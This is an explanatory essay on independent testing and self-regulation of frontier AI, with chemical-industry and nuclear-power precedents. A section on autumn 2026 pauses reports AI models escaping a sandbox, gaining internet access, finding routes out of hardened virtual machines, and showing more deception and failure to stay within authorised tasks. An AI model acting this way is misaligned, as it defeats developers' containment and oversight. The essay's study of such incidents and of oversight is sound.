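# Independent Testing of AI Systems and Industry Self-Regulation

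## What independent testing is, and the arguments for and against requiring it

Independent testing of AI systems means that people outside the company that built a system examine it or the company's safety work, and report what they find. Under self-regulation, companies set their own rules and check their own compliance, without being legally required to. So far, the companies that train the most capable AI models have done most of the safety testing themselves, and they have largely controlled the terms on which outsiders take part. Governments earlier had to choose between requiring independent testing and relying on self-regulation for aircraft, cars, medicines and company accounts, and they did not all choose the same way.

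### Who tests, and what each check establishes

The vocabulary of independent testing comes from product safety. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), sorts checks by who performs them. The maker of a product performs first-party checks. Someone with a user's interest in it, usually a customer, performs second-party checks. A third party neither provides the product nor has a user's interest in it. An outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control still counts as a first party. The standard also classes consumer-protection regulators as second parties, because they represent users. Writers on AI mostly ignore this and treat a government testing institute as a third party.

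Suppose a company says that its chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Several different procedures could bear on that claim.

An evaluation tests the chatbot itself. Testers ask it for help growing a pathogen, rephrase the request when it refuses, and record how often they get a usable answer. The result may not measure the right thing. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, gives the example of a pathogen test that measures general knowledge of microbiology but reveals little about the ability to build a weapon.

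An audit compares the company's claims and practices with a standard fixed in advance. The auditor might read the company's safety framework (its published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks), check that staff ran the promised tests on the version customers get, and then report a conclusion. An audit and a direct test of the system can give different results. A chatbot may refuse every harmful request in a test even though the company skipped half the tests it promised, and a company may follow every step of a procedure that is too weak to detect any problems.

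Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the chatbot meets a standard. If the company issues the statement itself, it is only a declaration. Accreditation assesses the tester or certifier, not the chatbot. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US standards institute NIST, explains that an accreditation body examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Here, it would check whether the certifier employs people who understand biological weapons and whether the company could influence the certifier's decisions.

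People in AI policy often use these words interchangeably. *Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that this habit could make them meaningless. A headline that a model "passed an outside audit" may refer to a few days of asking a chatbot questions.

### Independent and mandatory are separate choices

In September 2026 a coalition of civil society groups wrote to the US Senate that audits of AI models must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". The letter, which ARI (2026) (Americans for Responsible Innovation) published, needed both words, because either condition can hold without the other:

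- The law can require an outside tester. US rules on children's products do so, Carnahan and Phelps note, and penalties and a recall system back them up.
- Companies can agree to an outside tester without a law. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
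- The law can oblige a company to act and leave the checking to the company. New York's RAISE Act makes large developers publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties, but it does not make them use any, as the forum post *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out.
- A company can test its own product because it wants to. At a workshop in 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described this as standard practice in AI: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", in the account given by Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

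The arguments below are easier to follow if the two choices are kept separate, because several good reasons to use an outside tester do not by themselves justify requiring one by law.

### The case for requiring outside tests

The most familiar argument for requiring independent testing is that AI companies have a conflict of interest, because a company that wants to release a chatbot also decides whether it is safe enough to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure this puts on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Some of its many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they also have a stake in whether outside testing is required. The think tank interface adds that European law already requires outside assessors for medical devices and machines, and yearly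 outside scrutiny for the largest online platforms.

Tech Policy Press contrasts AI with drugs, which companies must test in clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. This comparison needs some care, because the companies run the trials themselves, while the government sets the rules and can keep a drug off the market. Congress created that power only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937, according to Brundage and colleagues.

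Independent testing can also reveal quality that customers cannot see. A customer comparing two chatbots can see the price and try out the answers, but cannot see how rigorously a company tested its claim about weapons or whether it left out a bad result. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details would help an attacker and others take an expert to interpret. So a careful company pays for thorough testing, a careless one makes the same claim for less, and buyers who cannot tell them apart will not pay extra for care. Economists call this adverse selection. An auditor who sees the confidential evidence can show buyers which company tested carefully, and that company can then charge for its care.

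That argument supports outside testing but does not obviously support requiring it. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test consumer products because buyers may avoid goods without a trusted mark. The US government's ENERGY STAR label, which depends on third-party certification, is also voluntary. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that insurers and investors may come to demand AI audits without a legal mandate.

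The case for a law is stronger when AI systems can harm people other than their customers. The victim of a biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help did not choose the chatbot and had no part in the contract. Even a fully informed customer has little reason to pay more to protect strangers, so customer demand alone will lead to less testing than the danger warrants.

Competition also discourages voluntary testing, because a company that waits three weeks for an auditor falls behind rivals that release their models in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues fear that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones will bear the cost and the public will remain exposed to the rest. Requiring testing removes this disadvantage among the companies the rule covers, though developers in other countries may escape it.

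Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. This is some direct evidence for outside testing, but weaker evidence for requiring it, because the developers had let the testers in voluntarily.

### The case for self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation object to comparing real companies with an ideal regulator. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that anyone who wants licences or audits has to show that government would do better, and that government may lack the necessary expertise, information and speed. Company staff have watched a model through training and know its odd behaviours, so the Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal ones but cannot replace them. It also says that few organisations can yet do outside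 assessments rigorously and securely.

This is a serious argument about who should do most of the testing, but a weaker one against having anyone check the result. *Nirvana AI Governance* itself says that self-regulation works especially well where users can see improvements and want them. That fits a chatbot's rudeness or arithmetic mistakes, but it fits weapons risk badly, since ordinary users would never notice a missing safeguard.

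The speed of AI development is probably the hardest problem for anyone writing a law that requires testing. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) calls the lag between innovation in laboratories and rules made by politicians and officials the "pacing problem". A statute that names a particular test may still require it after it has stopped being useful. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, concede that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in 2026 that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Internal testers face the same problem with methods, but they can change a test without waiting for a legislature.

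Testing can also expose secrets. To find out what information a chatbot can give about pathogens, testers may need a version with its refusals weakened or removed, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Companies also have to protect their training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from rivals and thieves. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers under strict terms. They acknowledge that sharing it has drawbacks, and their scheme restricts some material to a few auditors working on the company's premises.

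Complying with a testing rule requires lawyers, specialists and computing time, which take up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. The rule can therefore protect the biggest firms from competition. This is less of a concern if the rule applies only to companies training the most capable models, because few start-ups will ever have to comply.

Finally, a weak certificate may be worse than none. Financial auditing has long had what accountants call an expectations gap, in which the public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor has promised something much narrower. Similarly, a certificate for the chatbot might rest on a few hundred requests in English, but a hospital buying the chatbot might take the certificate to mean that it is safe. Critics of the industry share this worry. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September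 2026, warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A legal mandate increases the danger because it gives the certificate official standing.

Some proposals try to keep the speed of private rules without leaving companies to judge themselves. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) objects that self-regulation lacks political accountability, and suggests private regulators under government oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that specialised private bodies could write and enforce rules more cheaply than an agency, with a smaller information gap between regulator and company. Purely voluntary schemes also have defenders. In October 2026, the White House and leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono,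 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path toward a self-regulation standard, but noted questions it left open.

### Who held which view in 2023 and 2024

An early US consultation shows how these arguments divided the field. In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked for public comments on AI accountability. It published its conclusions in March 2024.

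Companies were divided over whether measures should be mandatory. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) lists among the supporters of mandatory measures the AI developer Anthropic, which recommended compulsory adversarial testing before release, and the trade union federation AFL-CIO, which wanted compulsory audits. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, wanted a milder rule requiring companies to disclose outside assurance or explain that nobody had done any accountability work. Supporters of a voluntary approach included the US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and OpenAI, which thought voluntary commitments were enough for matters such as testing before release.

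But in the same consultation, OpenAI also supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models, according to NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). Engine, which represents start-ups, argued that mandatory licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around the large companies. The software trade group BSA wanted the law to require impact assessments, but was content for companies to do them internally.

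Commenters also disagreed about the cost of audits and whether there were standards to audit against. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites the Chamber's estimate that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and the Certification Working Group's reply that this was modest compared with the cost of developing a system. HRPA, an association of human resources executives, opposed third-party audits in employment because mature standards for bias did not yet exist. NTIA concluded that AI needed a mix of internal and independent evaluations, that legal requirements might be necessary, and that the costs could be managed.

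Those positions have since changed. By September 2026, OpenAI was backing a measure that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body to test models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The objection about missing standards has held up better. When OpenAI published a plan for federal rules in June 2026, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the plan's third-party audits relied on methods nobody had yet developed.

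### Six questions for any testing regime

Many parties now favour some form of outside testing, so the details matter more than the label. Asking six questions makes those details clear.

1. Who tests? Company staff, a customer, a private auditor and a government institute know different things and answer to different people.
2. Who chooses and pays the tester? AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their auditors creates a fresh conflict of interest, and financial auditing has had scandals in which auditors depended on a few large clients.
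3. Against what standard? Carnahan and Phelps imagine a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the electric cord and omits the heating element. A pot could pass and still be dangerous.
4. With what access? Testers with "black-box" access can only put requests to a model and read the answers. "White-box" access opens up its weights and other internals, and an audit of the company may also need internal records and interviews with staff.
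5. When? The nonprofit SaferAI told NTIA that most risk assessment should come before training starts, since a model can be dangerous during training. CDT told it that checks before release miss how a system behaves in use.
6. What follows a failure? The tester might publish the result, or tell only the company. A regulator might fine the company, order a recall or block the release, and in a voluntary scheme the company may be free to release the model anyway.

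## What AI companies promised voluntarily, and what they did

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop and release AI. They agreed to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to have outsiders do the same. They also agreed to share information about risks, guard their model weights, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated pictures and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

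These promises left most of the six questions above to the companies. Each company could choose its outside testers, its standard and its timing, and faced no penalty for failure. The White House set up no way to check what the companies did, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trained a model about as good as GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. The September text instead compared new models with the company's own best model.

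At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework and define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

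Six companies made another set of promises to the White House on September 29, 2026, by signing an accord on "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. The accord is not legally binding, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

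### How a safety framework works

Of all these promises, the Seoul one comes closest to a working procedure, because a safety framework has to connect a test result to a decision. The frameworks differ in detail, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. The company sets a threshold, meaning a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed one.
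2. Staff test the model. The more careful companies use a version that does not refuse requests and give it extra tools, to find out the most it can do. The company decides which tests to run, how hard to try, and whether to invite anyone else.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on its answers, limits on who may use it, or tighter security around the weights. The company also judges whether the safeguards are good enough.
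4. Someone decides whether to release the model. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Its reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment and that xAI's does not define who decides.

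On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. OpenAI had written the threshold, assessed the model against it, chosen the safeguards and decided to release it. The company may have done all four well, but its framework did not require agreement from anyone outside the company.

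### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure whether companies kept their White House promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories, for a total of 480 decisions. Two researchers scored each one separately, using only documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from promises whose wording was hard to interpret, such as "advancing privacy".

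The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which does not fit the company scores it reports.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and only they had red-teamed their models for every listed risk. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading because half of the companies made no image or audio models, and most of those companies passed automatically.

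A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might reasonably keep quiet about it. Scores can also be too high, because points rest on companies' own descriptions of what they do. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% therefore mostly measures disclosure, and people outside the companies cannot tell whether it overstates or understates how well the companies acted on their commitments.

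The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on how responsibly they behave, regardless of what they promised. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators for nine companies. They also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall result and two of the six areas.

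| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. No company had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

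These grades depend heavily on judgement, and the Future of Life Institute is not neutral. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could be careful about testing and still lose marks on both. The detailed findings are more useful than the letter grades, but they too rely mainly on what companies chose to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

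### Promises missed and promises rewritten

Some promises were specific enough for outsiders to see that a company had missed them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, but neither had done so by June 2026.

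Safety reports have also come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety test results weeks later (TechCrunch, *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, April 2025). In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and missed the deadline.

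The frameworks' central promise was to stop if a model became too dangerous, and I think what happened to that promise is more important than these delays.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped safety pledges. Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, but the third version of its framework commits it only to considering a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival behaves differently. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

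Companies have a reasonable case for promising to stop only if their rivals are also being careful. If a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the dangerous model still gets built, by the company less likely to handle it well, so an unconditional promise might do little for safety. But the company making a conditional promise also decides whether its rivals have met the condition, and it usually cannot see inside their laboratories. If four companies each wait for proof that the other three are being careful, all four can continue without breaking their promises.

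### Pauses, a shelved model and a delay

In the months after that edition of the index, though, OpenAI did stop without waiting for other companies. It paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rivals, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

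OpenAI then stopped again on its own, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed, including training without live internet access and a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new containment, and they found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines, according to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

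During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

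On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to other projects, including alignment work. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next.

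The AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, estimates that the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because the delay holds up only one training run while the rest of the company's research continues.

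The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

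Anthropic said the delay was for making the weights harder to steal, which none of these figures measures. Six weeks of that work could be quite useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. To find out, outsiders would have to compare the company's security in November with its security in January, and the announcement gives them no way to do that.

### What a kept promise shows

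The events of autumn 2026 are evidence that companies regulating themselves will sometimes give up a release for the sake of safety. OpenAI held back a model that was ready to sell. Anthropic gave up six weeks in a race where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both companies acted without waiting for legislation, and some of their decisions concerned training, which a test just before public release would have come too late to affect.

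Amodei also explains why such restraint might spread, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices persuaded them to join Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Self-regulation could plausibly work this way, because good researchers are scarce and companies compete for them. However, the evidence is his own recollection, and four companies weakened their pause commitments.

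A few good decisions are weak evidence that self-regulation works. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so a company interested only in revenue might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too. The real test would be whether a company shelved a model that was profitable but dangerous to people other than its customers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far Astra fell short, or what the company would have done if a rival had been about to overtake it.

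The public record is also lopsided, because a company has good reason to announce a pause but little reason to disclose that its safety staff asked for one and were overruled. Without a list of the times a company considered stopping but went ahead, we can't tell whether two pauses and a shelved model are most of the cases that called for restraint or a small share of them. Similarly, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour after the White House promises or had simply promised what they were already doing. For example, all 16 companies report what their models can do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway.

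Employees can see some of what outsiders cannot, and several left that autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

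These resignations are evidence, but outsiders cannot easily weigh them because people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of those who know the facts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed and judged current models low-risk, though he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would lose the people most likely to argue for the next pause.

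OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against company standards, and Anthropic delayed its training run to meet a higher standard that it had recently set itself. Companies can also lower their own standards, as the rewritten pause commitments show. An outside tester could improve on this arrangement even without the power to block a release. If the tester recorded the standard before the tests and saw the results before the decision, the public could at least learn whether the company had followed its own rule. Companies could arrange this voluntarily, but one that expected an embarrassing result could decline, which is a reason to consider a legal requirement.

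## Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

The AI companies' promises are too recent to show how self-regulation works over decades, but chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies have longer records. Each industry began regulating itself after an accident at one company damaged the reputation of the rest. Researchers have found little evidence that self-regulation reduced pollution in the chemical industry. Nuclear plants became much safer and more reliable, though it is harder to say how much self-regulation contributed.

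### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, according to the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The main American trade association adopted the programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and only people near the plants distinguished one chemical company from another.

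Members had to follow six codes, with over 100 management practices for matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required companies to adopt these practices without setting the results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistently ignoring the codes but had never done so.

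This still had some chance of working, because executives could shame laggards at meetings and companies could teach one another cheaper ways to cut pollution. But a heavy polluter could also join to improve its reputation, change nothing, and hide among the cleaner members.

To find out which had happened, King and Lenox used the reports of toxic releases that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size, its branch of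 the industry and the year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care had made its members worse, but found no evidence that it had made them better. They also note that members may have done better on outcomes the study did not measure, such as accidents.

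Companies choose whether to join, which complicates this comparison. If those that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, slow progress could be a cause of membership rather than a result of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), tried to separate the two by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to end up in the programme for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. (This assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other.) Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, the researchers found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to the number of employees, by 7–9%.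 The average plant was cutting that figure by about 6% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly a year of progress.

The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005, which should have helped if the problem was the lack of an independent check. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit. One possible explanation is that a plant could pass with a well-documented waste-reduction programme even if its emissions stayed the same.

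The industry's own figures cannot show whether Responsible Care reduces emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities, but a fall among members means little without the figure for non-members. Between 1987 and 1996 the whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions, so a company could have advertised a large reduction even while falling behind the rest of the industry.

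Responsible Care may have done better at its other aim, protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found evidence that it reduced the harm that one member's troubles did to the rest of the industry. That protection also gave careful companies less reason to police careless ones.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Members fund it and their executives sit on its board, so it looks no more independent than the chemical association, but it does very different work.

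In 2011, the Deepwater Horizon commission reported that INPO sent a team of about 20 to inspect each nuclear plant every two years. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched operators respond to simulated events, and then took a week or two to write and review their report. INPO matches industry salaries, so its inspectors can know as much as the people they inspect. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that the process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

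Each site gets a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but as of 2011 no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honor that a former head of nuclear operations compared to winning an Academy Award.

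The grades also affect insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can see them and charges plants with better grades less. The insurer also requires a utility to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to cooperate, which would make insurance harder to get. As of INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it had never needed to suspend a member.

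INPO's most famous intervention was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, so it scheduled more inspections, met the company's officials and sent them increasingly detailed letters. INPO's concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to restart the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

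Plants became more reliable and safer for workers over this period. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen by a factor of seven.

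These figures come from INPO, and because every utility joined, researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. Government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, and the utilities had a commercial reason to improve, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, by an INPO executive's estimate. Still, such detailed inspections, with jobs and insurance at stake, very likely helped.

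The inspections did not catch every problem. In 2002, severe corrosion was found in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO blamed this partly on the plant's weak safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that monitors nuclear safety, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded inspector can be impartial. The public cannot easily judge these criticisms because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, though it encourages plants to let the NRC read them on site.

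### Why the outcomes differed

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first detailed account of how self-regulation transformed nuclear safety. The title refers to the utilities' shared reputation, since an accident at one plant could threaten them all. Shared reputation cannot fully explain the transformation, however, because chemical companies had one too. King and Lenox suggest that a trade association worried about reputation can try to improve public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem. That was less likely to be enough in nuclear power, because no publicity campaign could have undone the effects of another meltdown.

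The utilities could also see each other's conduct. Chief executives at INPO's private meetings knew which plant was doing badly and that engineers from other companies had been inside it. Members of Responsible Care knew mainly what other members chose to report. There were also far fewer companies to watch, with 26 utilities in 2011 compared with about 180 members of the chemical association. And because government regulation limited competition between utilities, they lost little by helping a struggling one.

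The two industries also differed in their sanctions. A utility that performed poorly could face higher insurance premiums, and INPO had the backing of the NRC, which could close the utility's plant. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The chemical association could threaten little beyond expulsion, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

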